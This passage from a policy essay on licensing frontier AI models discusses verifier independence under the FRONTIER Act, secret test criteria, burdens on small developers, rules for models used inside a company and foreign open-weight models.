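A company that chooses and pays its own verifier can replace a strict one. The market would also be tiny. If six developers were divided equally among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income.

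An experiment measured this effect in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and had some of their readings checked by other inspectors. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Smokestack readings are much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk, so the same reform might work less well for AI.

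The July FRONTIER Act includes some protection. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on their independence every year. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer had failed to act.

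This gives the verifier a strong reason to look for problems, but also to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. The developer would still choose the verifier, and since each verifier would propose its own tests when applying for a licence, the developer could pick the one with the easiest tests. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would remove that choice.

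Government evaluators can also grow too close to a company. Officials may hope to work there later, and fees can make an agency depend on the firms it regulates. Drug companies' fees, for example, pay for most of the FDA's drug programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but normally limits each posting to seven years, and the same rule would suit evaluators inside AI companies. Publishing the reasons for each decision would also help, because outsiders could notice if one company kept getting easier treatment.

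Political influence is also a danger, because a president who can approve models can reward friendly companies and punish others. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would at least be subject to a hearing and court review. Any approval system needs similar protection, including a right of appeal for a company that waits months without an answer.

### Secret criteria

Nobody had published the standard that Lutnick applied to Anthropic in June, so no other developer could learn from the case. An official might reply that developers could cheat on a published test by training their models on its questions, and that describing a dangerous ability in detail may help attackers.

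China's standard shows that a government can publish a test's pass mark while keeping the questions secret. An American regulator could state which abilities it tests for, what result would block a release and how a developer can challenge the result, while keeping the test confidential. A court could review the confidential material in private.

### Small developers

Approval tends to favour established companies because much of the cost is the same for every applicant. The fee alone for a new drug application with clinical data is over $4 million. Frontier developers already spend far more than that on training, so a similar fee would hardly stop them, but months of waiting could ruin a start-up with one product.

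The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this through its tiers. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, calls it a targeted bill that would replace a patchwork of fifty state standards (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

The tiers may exempt too many developers from the stricter requirements. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on development but earned only $40 million would be in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework, audit or verifier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the GPT-5 estimate suggests they might, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

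### Models used inside a company

A rule that begins at release would not cover unreleased prototypes, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, or any model that a company uses only to build its successor. The SAFE draft addresses this gap most directly by requiring tests before internal use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his proposal includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Critics quoted in the article want a ban on superintelligent AI and consider his proposal too weak.

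Internal use is hard to define because developers constantly run unfinished models to see whether training is working. A sensible rule might allow isolated tests without permission and require an evaluation before a model can access the internet, write code for the company's own systems or help train its successor. Somebody outside the company would need regular access to its logs to check that the company followed the rule.

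### Open-weight models from abroad

A Chinese developer that publishes its weights has little reason to ask the US government for approval. If American developers had to wait for approval and Chinese developers didn't, some customers would switch to Chinese models, and American officials would learn less about how people used AI.

The law could still apply to companies within U.S. jurisdiction. A foreign manufacturer can't sell an unapproved drug in the United States, and Congress could similarly forbid American cloud hosts from offering an unapproved frontier model, whoever trained it. Individuals could still download the model from a foreign site and run it themselves.

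The effect on competition depends on how long the review takes. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so a 60-day review might use up part of that lead, and a year-long review could use up all of it. Once a foreign developer has published a model with a dangerous ability, refusing to approve an American model with the same ability prevents little further harm.
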